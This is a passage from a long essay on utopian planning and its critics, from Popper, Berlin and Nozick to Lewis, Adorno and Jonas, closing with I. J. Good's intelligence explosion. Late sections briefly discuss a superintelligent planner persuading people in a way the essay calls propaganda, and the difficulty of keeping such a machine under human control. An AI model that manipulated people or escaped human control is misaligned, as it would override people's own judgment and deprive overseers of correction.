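Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is one half, and the head office can keep track of only ten cafés. Under the formula, central control is then better only if coordination makes effort at least about fifteen times as valuable. If AI lets the head office keep track of all 100, that threshold falls to about one and a half times.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the knowledge could flow the other way. Head offices have their own expertise in marketing and supply, and an AI that gave this expertise to a local café owner might let her do without the chain. He also doubted that a model of firms could support conclusions about command economies. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a different model, in which advanced AI makes firms larger but less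 centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept that AI may struggle with rare cases, and that laws or public preferences may keep people in charge of some decisions.

Goldfarb is right to doubt the leap from Walmart's planning to planning a whole economy. Walmart plans on a huge scale, but it buys from suppliers who can refuse its terms and sells to customers who can shop elsewhere, so it can use prices it did not invent. A single planner for the whole economy would not have these prices. It might try to infer what people want by watching them, but people often do not know what they would give up for something until they have to choose.

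Another danger is that people would stop producing the knowledge such a planner needs. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people who learn something for their own purposes usually add to what everyone knows. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), very accurate AI advice can lead people to put so little effort into learning that this shared knowledge eventually disappears. The result depends on how readily people give up learning, and on AI not replacing the lost knowledge with its own discoveries.

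The Great Leap suggests a more immediate problem, because provincial officials already had much of the information that Beijing needed and hid it out of fear. A powerful computer in Beijing would have based its plans on false harvest figures. Satellites and AI would make a lie about 450 tonnes of rice easy to detect today. But a ruler who purges ministers for reporting bad news can also order engineers to build an AI that avoids reporting it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralising economic power can centralise political power too, and this would make such rulers harder to remove.

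### Whether utopian belief caused the killing

Many writers blame utopian belief itself for these deaths. They argue that people who think they can create permanent happiness for everyone will accept almost any harm in pursuing it, and will see anyone who resists as an enemy of humanity. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia are perhaps the best example. In 1975 they emptied the cities and abolished money to create a pure farming society at once. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died from execution, overwork and hunger in less than four years.

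The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard disagrees, arguing in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that ideology matters a great deal but that utopian goals are not the main part of it. Those who organise mass killings usually justify them with familiar ideas about security, such as the need to defeat traitors and protect the country in a crisis. Extreme ideologies make these ideas deadly by portraying unarmed civilians as dangerous criminals. Most of the killers are not passionate believers. Some half accept the official story, and others go along with it for their careers or because everyone around them does.

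Governments without any utopian plan have also killed civilians on a huge scale. Leader Maynard studied the Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya villagers and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities alongside Stalin's repression and the Rwandan genocide. In Guatemala, the army was trying to defeat a guerrilla movement and keep the existing order.

His account also fits much of what Stalin did. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine", and the following spring he accused starving peasants of waging a silent war against the state. During the Great Terror of 1937–38, when he feared that hidden enemies would help invaders in a coming war, the police shot about 700,000 people. Moscow gave each region a quota for executions, and many local officials asked for a larger one.

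Leader Maynard's account fits the Great Leap less well, because it concerns campaigns that deliberately target civilians, and most of the people who starved in China were not targets. Mao's government depended on the peasants' support and gained nothing from their deaths. His faith in the Leap explains better than fear of enemies why he believed reports of impossible harvests and sent away the food, though fear better explains why he purged Peng and why officials in Xinyang persecuted peasants who could not meet their quotas.

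The two motives also strengthened each other. A leader who is certain that a plan must succeed will look for saboteurs when it fails, as Stalin did when the grain did not arrive. But utopian belief alone does not produce a massacre. Robert Owen's followers also thought they could build a perfect society, at New Harmony in Indiana. When the community failed after about two years, they quarrelled over the property. Owen had no police to keep them there, so many went home.

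## Popper, Berlin and the case against blueprints

Defenders of utopian planning can always blame the Soviet and Chinese disasters on bad leaders, so those disasters do not prove that every attempt to design a perfect society would fail. Two philosophers thought the attempt itself was a mistake, whoever led it. Karl Popper (1902–1994) attacked what he called the blueprint, a detailed design of a whole society drawn up before building begins. He argued that anyone who carried one out would have to use force and would lose the ability to learn from mistakes. Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) argued that a perfect society is impossible even in principle.

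Popper and Berlin both saw political violence when young. Berlin was seven when revolution broke out in Petrograd in 1917. Popper was a sixteen-year-old communist in Vienna when police shot several unarmed demonstrators in 1919. He left the movement after deciding that it asked people to risk others' lives for a future it could not guarantee.

### Rival ideals and the use of force

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, Popper argued that trying to build an ideal society leads planners to suppress opposition. He was responding to the plausible view that, because acting rationally means choosing good means to an end, a rational politician must first decide what the ideal society looks like and then work out how to reach it. Popper replied that science cannot settle which ideal to choose, just as physics cannot settle whether to build an atomic bomb. Argument helps, but some disagreements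 will survive it, as religious ones do. Planners who need everyone to work towards one ideal must therefore win over their rivals or crush them. The work also takes decades, during which people's ideals change, so the planners must suppress criticism or keep changing course without reaching any ideal.

Popper's argument is weak where it infers that force must settle disagreements about ends because argument cannot. People who disagree about ends can also vote, compromise or go their separate ways. But a vote can change a plan halfway through, which is a serious problem if the plan brings its benefits only when complete. Popper's argument therefore works best against such plans, whose supporters have the most to lose from letting people change their minds.

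Sand (2024) adds in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* that ordinary reformers coerce people too, citing Barbara Goodwin's point that the liberal founders of the welfare state used the law to override vested interests. This is true, but the next parliament can reverse reforms made by law, for example by repealing a tax.

Popper did not object to political ideals as such, and noted that people had once thought civil peace impossible. He advised reformers to fight "concrete evils" such as disease and illiteracy by direct means, and to leave happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree on evils more easily than on ideals, because those who suffer from evils can describe them. But people who agree that poverty is bad may still disagree about how to end it. Popper's first example, a minimum income for everyone, is still controversial almost eighty years later. In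 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about ending misery could do it by painlessly killing everyone. Popper avoids this conclusion because he also held that people have a right to arrange their own lives.

### Why planners cannot learn from changing everything at once

Popper's second argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is that reformers learn by comparing what they expected with what happened, which works only if they can tell which change had which effect. Suppose a government introduces three reforms together and output falls. One reform may have done all the damage while the others helped. Three reforms can be combined in eight ways, including making none, and the government has seen only what happens with none and with all three. With ten reforms there are 1,024 combinations, and it would still have seen only two.

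Popper's alternative was "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers make small adjustments, watch for unwanted effects, and correct or reverse what fails. He accepted that a long series of such adjustments could transform a society, for example by making incomes much more equal.

Sand replies that ordinary governments also make enormous changes. Conscription takes a basic freedom from every citizen of a certain age, yet nobody calls it utopian. Popper himself conceded that the difference lay less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. Sand thinks that caution suits people who are already safe and fed, and that a government facing invasion or a pandemic may have to act drastically.

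A more fundamental problem is that some reforms only work together. Sand takes an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A society in which everyone obeyed the rules might not need a government with the power to enforce them, but abolishing that power first would be a disaster. Suppose a society scores 10. Reform A alone would lower the score to 6 and reform B alone to 7, but both together would raise it to 15. A piecemeal reformer who tries each in turn sees the score fall, reverses the change and never discovers that the two reforms together would improve the society.

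This does limit Popper's method, but it helps planners little unless they already know which combination works. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, since it could hardly change one street at a time. But the Swedes could see that driving on the right worked in Norway, whereas planners of a perfect society have no existing example to copy.

### Why nobody can predict history

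Marx and Engels avoided blueprints and relied on a forecast instead. Popper's third argument opposed such forecasts. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would have made it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. Hayek had argued that planners lack knowledge that other people have, and Popper added that they also lack knowledge that nobody has yet.

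The argument does not rule out every forecast. Keynes predicted the growth of incomes quite well without knowing which inventions would bring it about. Popper also allowed predictions of the form "if a government does this, that will follow", which are all that a cautious reformer needs. His argument does refute the claim that history must end in a particular kind of society. It is also a problem for detailed blueprints, since a new invention may make many of the details pointless.

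### Berlin: whether all good things fit together

Berlin's main objection would apply even to a planner who made no mistakes. In *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he described three beliefs he had found in thinkers from Plato to Condorcet: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and the true answers all fit together. On this view, anyone who knew all the answers would know what a perfect life is. He thought Hegel and Marx had kept the hope of such a life but expected it only at the end of history.

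Berlin began to doubt that the answers fit together when he read Machiavelli. Machiavelli thought that a state like ancient Rome needed proud and forceful citizens, and that people who lived by Christian humility would be trampled in it. He thought nobody could have both moralities, but he did not say that either was false. Berlin came to believe that many real goods conflict and that there is no single correct way to rank them, a view now called value pluralism. He denied that this made values a matter of taste, like preferring coffee to champagne, arguing that we can understand why someone would live for honour or for mercy even if we would not.

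Justice and mercy are one of his examples. Suppose two men commit a robbery together, and the law sets six years in prison for each. One of them is the only parent of a sick child. Justice seems to require six years for both, and mercy would let the father go home. Suppose we measure how badly a sentence of *s* years fails each value by squaring its distance from what that value requires, and give justice a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and mercy the rest. The total loss is

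*w*(6 − *s*)² + (1 − *w*)*s*²

and it is smallest when *s* = 6*w*. A judge who weighs the two equally will give the father three years, and one who gives justice twice the weight of mercy will give him four. The loss never falls to zero unless the judge ignores one of the values completely. This is what it means for goods to conflict. Berlin's further claim, that there is no single correct ranking, means that no value of *w* is the right one for every judge.

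The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to Berlin that such conflicts may come from bad definitions. A law against murder reduces liberty if liberty means doing whatever you like, but not if it means doing what you like while respecting other people's rights. Someone could similarly say that true justice already makes allowance for the sick child. Berlin had already argued that people who reconcile values in this way are no longer talking about the values we know. His argument dismisses the idea too quickly, since people sometimes do misunderstand a value, as slave owners did when they claimed the liberty to own others. But a new definition of justice would not console the other robber, who still serves longer for the same crime.

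Another reply is that a richer society could prevent the conflict from arising. In Seattle in the early 1960s, a committee had to choose which patients with kidney failure would get one of the few places on dialysis machines, and so who would live. More machines and public money later made that choice unnecessary. Similarly, better medicine might cure the child, and less poverty might prevent the robbery. This is a good answer to Berlin's claim that a world without such conflicts is incoherent, at least where the values are needed mainly because something has gone wrong. It works less well for his other examples, such as spontaneity and careful planning, because nobody, however rich, can live a life that is both completely spontaneous and completely planned.

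Berlin's argument rules out a society in which nobody loses anything of value, but not one far better than ours. He accepted this. He wanted governments to balance competing claims and above all to prevent extreme suffering, and admitted that this solution was "a little dull".

### Herzen and the people who hold up the floor

Berlin also blamed utopian belief itself for the mass killings of the twentieth century. He found an answer to that belief in *From the Other Shore*, which the Russian radical Alexander Herzen wrote around the failed revolutions of 1848. In one passage a speaker asks whether we want to condemn the living to be caryatids, the stone women who hold up the roofs of Greek temples, supporting a floor on which others will one day dance. He adds that an "infinitely remote" goal is a trap, and that a real goal has to be nearer and should at least give workers their wages or some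 pleasure in the work.

Suppose a village has one sack of grain. It can eat the grain, or plant it and leave two sacks to the next generation, which faces the same choice and could leave four. Planting always makes a later meal larger, so if every generation chooses the larger future meal, nobody will ever eat. Popper likewise said that utopians would have to sacrifice each future period for the one after it.

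People working towards a goal that can be reached, such as eradicating smallpox, do not fall into this trap. Parents also make sacrifices for their children willingly, unlike Herzen's caryatids, whom nobody asked. Herzen's objection is therefore strongest when the goal keeps receding and other people must make sacrifices for it without having agreed to. The philosopher Peter Singer has raised a similar worry about longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly in what we do now.

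Berlin presented Herzen as a thinker much like himself, but Herzen also wrote in 1848, "long live chaos and destruction!" Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese article on *From the Other Shore*, warns that part of the book is dialogue and that we cannot simply take the speakers' views as Herzen's. Even so, the argument about the floor is just as good whoever made it.

### Nozick's many utopias

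In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework that would let people who want different things live in different communities. People could form communities with whatever rules they liked, and anyone could leave. A minimal state would stop the communities from attacking one another and protect the right to leave. Nozick argued that there is much reason to think no one community "will serve as ideal for all people" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023).

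Nozick supported this with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its inhabitants, just by thinking of it. The inhabitants can also create worlds and leave for them. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another stable world that they would rather live in. If you create a world in which you are emperor and take half of what everyone produces, your subjects will imagine the same world without you and move there.

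In *The framework for utopia*, Bader explains that a stable world is the best possible one by the standards of the people in it, so different people will have different utopias. As Nozick knew, the definition is circular, because it uses the word "stable" to define stability. It also assumes a limit to how good a world can be, because people who could always imagine something better would never stop leaving.

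Bader also points out that in real communities, unlike imagined worlds, moving is a burden and people can be coerced. Suppose a woman values life in her village at 60 and life in another at 80, but would lose 30 by moving. She stays, so the absence of departures does not show that anybody is happy. Unequal power makes this worse. A right to leave does not oblige anyone else to let you in, and someone who needs expensive care may find no community that will accept her.

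*Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that children are a harder case, because Nozick's framework allows highly illiberal communities. Children did not choose their community, cannot leave it on their own, and may never learn that others exist. Nozick admitted that someone would have to tell them about the alternatives, even where their parents objected. The question also arises in practice, as in 1972, when the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at about fourteen.

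Checking what children learn and helping poor people to move would require a larger state than Nozick's minimal one, but that is no reason to give up the framework. A more serious limit is that communities share a climate, diseases and the danger of war, so people cannot escape these by moving from one to another.

### What utopian thinking is good for

Sand defends technological utopias as something to think about, not as plans to carry out. Theories of justice usually assume that goods are scarce, people die, and altruism is limited. A story about a society without one of these conditions shows which parts of a theory depend on it. Without scarcity, for instance, we would have to ask whether inequality still matters. Sand also hopes that such stories will make people see the present as something they can change. This is a good case for reading utopias, but it does not answer Popper, who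 objected to attempts to build them.

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three psychology studies, which found that imagining an ideal society made people more willing to criticise and change their own, partly because they compared the two.

The kind of utopia also seems to matter. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Greens or space invaders*, asked some people to imagine a green city with clean energy and just enough for everyone. Others imagined a high-tech city where everyone was wealthy and machines met almost every need, and a control group described an ordinary day. In the first study, of 124 people, neither city increased the desire for change overall. But the more people liked the green city, the more change they wanted, and the more likely they were to give part of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. This is weak evidence, since environmentalists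 would probably like the city and would have given the money anyway.

The second study, of 288 people, is better evidence. Those who had imagined the green city were more willing than either of the other groups to do things like sign environmental petitions. The high-tech city didn't motivate people in either study, even when they liked it. Participants thought ordinary people could do less to bring about the high-tech city than the green one, perhaps because few people expect to invent advanced technology.

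Most of these results concern what people say they will do. *What could be?* reports that, in another study, utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but did not affect their collective action. *From imagination to activism* describes a link between being able to picture a sustainable world and writing to an environment ministry, but activists may have had more practice at picturing one.

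Utopian thinkers also want different utopias. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues found that people in the United States towards both ends of the political spectrum think about ideal societies somewhat more than those in the centre. If so, the people keenest on an ideal society are also the least likely to agree on one, as Popper feared.

### What a far more intelligent planner would change

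If a planner far more intelligent than any human took over the work, it could settle questions about means. Berlin wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that these are the only questions left where people agree on ends, and that "experts or machines" can answer them. Many political arguments are partly about means. Two parties may fight over the minimum wage although both want poor people to earn more, and a planner that could predict the effects would remove much of their disagreement.

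A superintelligence would also weaken Popper's argument about learning, because it could separate the effects of ten reforms made at once using far less evidence than we would need, and it might find reforms that work only in combination. It would still need trials and a way to undo mistakes, since people's reactions to a reform depend partly on whether they trust whoever is imposing it.

Popper's argument about prediction would still apply to a very intelligent planner, but in a narrower form. He thought it applied to machines too, because no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The planner might foresee what human scientists will discover, but it could not know its own discoveries in advance, and those might change society most.

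More intelligence could by itself settle which ends to pursue only if moral questions have true answers that a better mind could find, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Even if the planner found the right weight to give mercy, people might not accept it. The planner could try to persuade them, and it might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Popper held that someone who argues, unlike a propagandist, is also ready to be convinced. A planner certain of its answer would not be open to that, so by his standard its persuasion would be propaganda.

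The planner might make people rich enough to avoid many of Berlin's conflicts, but not those in which choosing one good means giving up another. If it could deliver its benefits within a few years, they would no longer be infinitely remote, though Herzen could still ask whether the people who bore the risks had agreed to them. It could also make it easy to move between Nozick's communities and teach every child about the other communities. But if the same planner ran them all, people who objected to it would have no community to move to.

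## Lewis, Adorno and Jonas: the case against mastering nature

Popper and Berlin objected to designing a perfect society, while C. S. Lewis, Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Hans Jonas objected to the earlier goal of Bacon and Descartes, control over nature. Lewis, Horkheimer and Adorno developed their arguments during the Second World War, and Jonas fought in it. They had watched Germany, one of the most scientifically advanced countries, use its skill for conquest and mass murder, and they argued that control can do harm even when it works as planned.

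### Lewis on who holds the power

Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and popular Christian writer, made his case in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He began with the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. He argued that a passenger who buys a ticket gains no power of her own, because whoever controls the aeroplane can refuse to carry her. Other people can also use aeroplanes to bomb her and radio to send her propaganda. People who use contraception for selective breeding decide what their descendants will be like without asking them. Lewis concluded that humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

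Lewis's claim goes too far if it means that nobody else gains. The people who made smallpox vaccine could have withheld it, but now that the disease is gone, nobody needs their permission to be free of it. Lewis's more careful version, that each new power over nature is a power over people *as well*, is much easier to defend.

Lewis argued that each generation shapes the next and throws off some of what it inherited. If one generation learned to give its descendants any character it liked, all later generations would be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation would have decided how they used the machines. Lewis thought a few hundred planners might rule billions of people in this way. Earlier educators had also wanted such control. John Locke recommended that children wear leaky shoes and be discouraged from poetry, but children were too stubborn for such schemes to work.

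Not every change to our descendants is like this. Removing the gene for Huntington's disease, which slowly destroys the brain, would leave a child with more choices, while making a child obedient would leave fewer. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a similar line in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He would allow a genetic change only if we can safely assume that the future person would agree to it, as when it prevents a terrible disease. He pointed out that children can argue with their upbringing but not with their parents' choice of genes.

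Later generations might also use the same tools to undo their ancestors' changes. In *The Invention of Man*, a reply to Lewis, Jordan (2008) notes that whether they would want to depends on what those changes were. If their ancestors had made them content with their own design, they would not want to undo it.

### Whether votes or consent would help

Lewis thought public control would only change who held the power, giving it to majorities over minorities and to governments over everyone else. This is too pessimistic about most technologies. If 60 per cent of voters choose to build a dam, the other 40 per cent can persuade enough of them to win the next election and stop a second one. But if the 60 per cent require every newborn to have a brain that shares their opinions, eventually nobody will vote against them. Democracy limits power because people can change their minds, so it offers little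 protection against a technology that prevents this, unless a constitution forbids it.

Consent is a better reply to Lewis when adults change only themselves. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, explains that transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's body or to refuse. He is wary of this emphasis on choice, partly because it makes individuals responsible for whatever goes wrong. Adults may also be pressured into consenting. If most pilots took a drug that let them manage on four hours' sleep, airlines might stop hiring those who refused it. Consent therefore meets Lewis's objection only where people can refuse without losing their livelihood, and not in the case of the unborn, who cannot consent.

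### What standard the planners would have left

The last step of Lewis's argument concerns the planners, whom he called the Conditioners. He used the Chinese word *Tao* for the basic moral rules he found in many traditions, such as kindness, justice and duties to parents and children. Teachers in the past had to obey the rules they taught, but the Conditioners would decide which conscience to produce in everyone else. Lewis argued that no sense of duty could guide them, because duty would be among the things they were deciding. They would have only their impulses left, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. He concluded that humanity's final conquest of nature would leave nature ruling humanity through the whims of a few people.

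This is the weakest step. A teacher who learned to make pupils believe that two and two make five would still know that they make four. Similarly, planners who could give people any conscience they chose might still have good reasons to think cruelty wrong. They would lose those reasons only if they had already stopped believing in right and wrong, and learning to shape minds does not force anyone to stop.

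Jordan offers them another guide, self-knowledge. He imagines a man who wants to stop liking chocolate. The man can ask why he likes it, what part it has played in his life and what would happen if he stopped. He can then judge this desire by the rest of what he values. But a cruel man might understand himself perfectly and decide to become crueller, so self-knowledge helps only people who already have some decent values. Jordan half concedes this when he says that everything depends on a person's state of mind when they make the choice. He also deliberately leaves aside Lewis's point about power over others.

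Lewis allowed that people can improve morality from within, much as a great poet changes a language he loves. Planners who worked this way would have more than impulse to guide them. His argument still applies to rulers who think they answer to no standard, because everyone else would depend on their moods.

### Horkheimer and Adorno on reason as a tool

The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile and published it in 1947. They asked why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism just when it had the means to live well, and they began their answer with Bacon. They argued that people learned to control nature because they feared it. To control things, people ignored what was particular about each one and treated it as an example of a type that they could count and exchange. A forester, for example, sees a forest as cubic metres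 of timber. Firms and governments then came to see people the same way, as quantities of workers or soldiers.

Horkheimer and Adorno argued that people who want to control nature must also control the nature in themselves. Their main illustration was the story in Homer's *Odyssey* of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his rowers' ears with wax so that they keep rowing, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song but cannot act on it. In Horkheimer and Adorno's reading, he survives by suppressing his own desires and commanding other people's labour, and the song becomes harmless entertainment for him.

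Horkheimer called the resulting kind of thinking "instrumental reason". People can use it to compare ways of reaching a goal, but it cannot show whether the goal is worth reaching, so officials can use it to run a death camp as easily as a hospital. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that someone who reasoned only in this way could find no decisive argument against murder.

Horkheimer and Adorno's theory covers almost everything from Homer's poems to Hollywood films, and one episode in the Odyssey cannot confirm it. Britain and Sweden had much the same science as Germany but did not become fascist, and the Nazis relied on racial myths as well as efficient administration. Counting people also doesn't have to mean treating them as things. In 1854, for example, the London doctor John Snow mapped cholera deaths house by house and traced them to a water pump.

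Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, raised a more basic objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If all reasoning is a tool of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and nobody has a good reason to believe it. Horkheimer and Adorno had seen the difficulty, since their preface says a free society depends on enlightened thought. But they only hinted at what a better kind of reason would be.

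Habermas tried to supply one in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He argued that people use language to get their way, but also to reach an understanding, in which case the listener is free to disagree and ask for reasons. Suppose a manager tells a nurse that she must work on Sunday. The nurse can ask whether the ward is really short of staff, whether the manager has the right to demand it, and whether he means what he says. If the manager answers honestly and is ready to give way, the two are reasoning together and neither is controlling the other.

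This defeats the claim that reason always dominates, though it doesn't show that people often reason in this better way. Habermas himself warned that markets and bureaucracies were taking over matters that people used to settle by talking. Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint is more convincing when applied to a particular project. Thomas, who draws on Adorno, applies it to transhumanism, whose supporters want much longer lives and much greater intelligence and well-being. He notes that they say the least about well-being, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

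### Bloch and Jonas on whether true humanity exists yet

Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist, was far more hopeful. In *The Principle of Hope* (three volumes, 1954–1959), he examined daydreams, fairy tales, buildings and plans for perfect health. He thought they were more than escapism, because people and the world are unfinished and a daydream can be about something that does not exist yet but could. He distinguished idle wishes from "concrete utopia", hopes based on tendencies already at work in the world, and believed that Marx had shown how to identify these. In Bloch's view, true humanity does not exist yet, and people who live with want and class rule are only fragments of what they could become.

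Like Marx, Bloch would not describe the future in detail. In *Thinking and behaving “Otherwise”*, Franzini Tibaldeo (2019) recounts a 1964 conversation in which Bloch and Adorno agreed that a finished picture of utopia would lead people to mistake some modest improvement for the real thing. Bloch was less cautious about technology, and wrote that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium would be enough to make the Sahara and Gobi deserts disappear.

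Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German Jewish philosopher who emigrated in 1933 and later taught in New York, answered him in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Suárez Muller (2023), in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism*, gives two of Jonas's reasons for rejecting utopia. Like Popper, he thought utopians would use violence, and he also thought the earth could not supply the abundance they promised. He argued that all production gives off heat, so endless growth would eventually warm the planet even without greenhouse gases.

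The physics is correct, but the problem is far off. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the earth's surface. If this heat grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach 4 watts per square metre in about 230 years, which would have roughly the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway.

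Jonas's most important reply to Bloch was that true humanity has always been present, in its greatness and its wretchedness, and that nobody can separate the two. *Hans Jonas' Image Theory* (Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, 2024) explains that Jonas traced what makes people human through tools, then pictures, and then graves, which show that people had begun to reflect on their own lives. Someone who painted a cave wall and buried a friend was therefore already fully human. If Bloch were right, that person would have been an incomplete human being, and a government might feel entitled to sacrifice people alive today to produce complete ones.

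Jonas is right about what people are owed, but much of Bloch's hope is compatible with that. A child who cannot read is as human as a professor, and we still have good reason to teach her. It is also doubtful that all our faults are inseparable from our virtues. A world with no freedom to do wrong might well lose something important, but a world with less torture would not. Jonas's point is strongest against plans to replace human beings with a better kind. G. A. Cohen later gave a broader argument for keeping existing valuable things, even when something better could replace them.

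### Why Jonas wanted new rules

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older moral codes dealt with how people treat those around them, because nobody could do lasting damage to nature or to the distant future. The effects of modern technology add up, outlive the people who caused them and often cannot be reversed. He called this a "utopian" drift. Even without a plan, people end up deciding what kind of planet and what kind of human beings there will be. Those most affected have no say, because "the unborn are powerless".

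Jonas used the defeat of ageing as an example. If people stopped dying, he argued, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the curiosity of those who see it for the first time. If the population stays level and everyone lives for *L* years, the share of people under twenty is 20 / *L*. That is a quarter when people live for eighty years, and one in forty when they live for eight hundred. This would be a real loss, but few people would want to halve today's lifespans to have more children in the world. Jonas admitted to a bias here and said he only wanted to show that people would now have to choose.

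Jonas's new principle was that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He thought it went beyond Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could consistently act on the same principle, because a generation could, without contradiction, enjoy itself and let humanity end.

Jonas tried to ground this duty in biology. According to Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, he argued that every living thing works to stay alive, so its life has value for it. From this he inferred that purpose is good in itself and ought to exist. The inference is shaky, because the malaria parasite also works to stay alive and we have no duty to help it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, reports that Jonas conceded in an endnote that his starting point exploits a "spontaneous preference". But most people already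 believe that humanity should continue, so they can act on his practical advice without a proof.

### The two rules

Jonas's first rule is to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, because people's power to act now exceeds their ability to predict the results, and because the worst outcomes cannot be undone. He also recommended fear as a way to find out what matters, since people often notice that they value something only when they might lose it. Because nobody naturally fears for strangers in the distant future, he thought we have a duty to imagine what could happen to them.

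The second rule is never to gamble with the "existence or the essence of man as a whole". "Existence" rules out risking extinction. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes Jonas's view that humanity must continue whether or not it has deserved to. "Essence" also rules out a future in which our descendants survive but can no longer take responsibility for anything, like the contented subjects in *Brave New World*.

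Alarming forecasts are hard to check afterwards, because a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's remark that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because the purpose of a warning is to prevent what it predicts. His point is fair to people who warned about the ozone layer, since scientists had measured the damage before governments banned the chemicals responsible. But Malthus was an alarmist too, and he used his forecast to argue against public relief for the poor.

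### The risk of refusing a technology

Refusing a technology can also be dangerous. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations early and burned more coal and gas instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Each choice in such a case has a bad forecast, so no one can decide between them by following a rule to listen to the bad forecast. Suárez Muller similarly complains that Jonas calls one-sidedly for caution when responsible politics also needs a vision of the future to work towards.

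The first rule still works if we treat it as a rule about the burden of proof. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. That fear deserved a serious answer before anyone switched on the machine, and physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth.

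The second rule has a similar problem. Suppose a new technology has a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, but would prevent a pandemic that has a one in 500 chance of doing so. Taken literally, the rule forbids both building the technology and refusing it. A better version would require choosing whichever option is less dangerous for humanity as a whole, and ignoring risks too small to estimate.

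Even this weaker version rules out accepting a 1 per cent risk of extinction as protection against asteroids. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly much lower. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are too recent for the same calculation, so a technology that made them less dangerous might be worth some risk.

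Jonas had already answered part of the objection. He accepted that a leader might risk everything to save a country from destruction, but not to improve a life that was already bearable, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison fits individuals, who all face death, but Jonas was concerned with humanity, which carries on when individuals die. Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably reject his second rule, but caring about later generations as well gives much more reason to keep it.

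Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Jonas suggested that only a well-meaning tyranny might be able to make people consume less, and that it might have to deceive them. Dinneen argues in his defense that he meant to frighten readers into changing voluntarily, so that tyranny wouldn't be needed. A government that acted on Jonas's suggestion would have the kind of power over others that Lewis feared. It would also lose the critics who could tell it when a forecast was wrong, as Mao did when he purged Peng Dehuai.

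## Superintelligence becomes the route to utopia, 1965 to 2014

Condorcet, Marx and the Soviet planners all expected humans to work out how to build a better society. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that people might need to invent only one more thing, a machine cleverer than themselves, which could work out the rest. Utopians would then not need to know how to cure ageing or run an economy, as long as the machine could find out how and would help.

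### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped to break German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for what is now called a superintelligence. Such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

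Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also quotes a 1962 chapter in which Good expected these machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions". Good thought they would have to, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and would cause unemployment by designing efficient robots.

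Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him. The condition is also awkward, because humans would have to trust the machine's advice before they knew how to control it.

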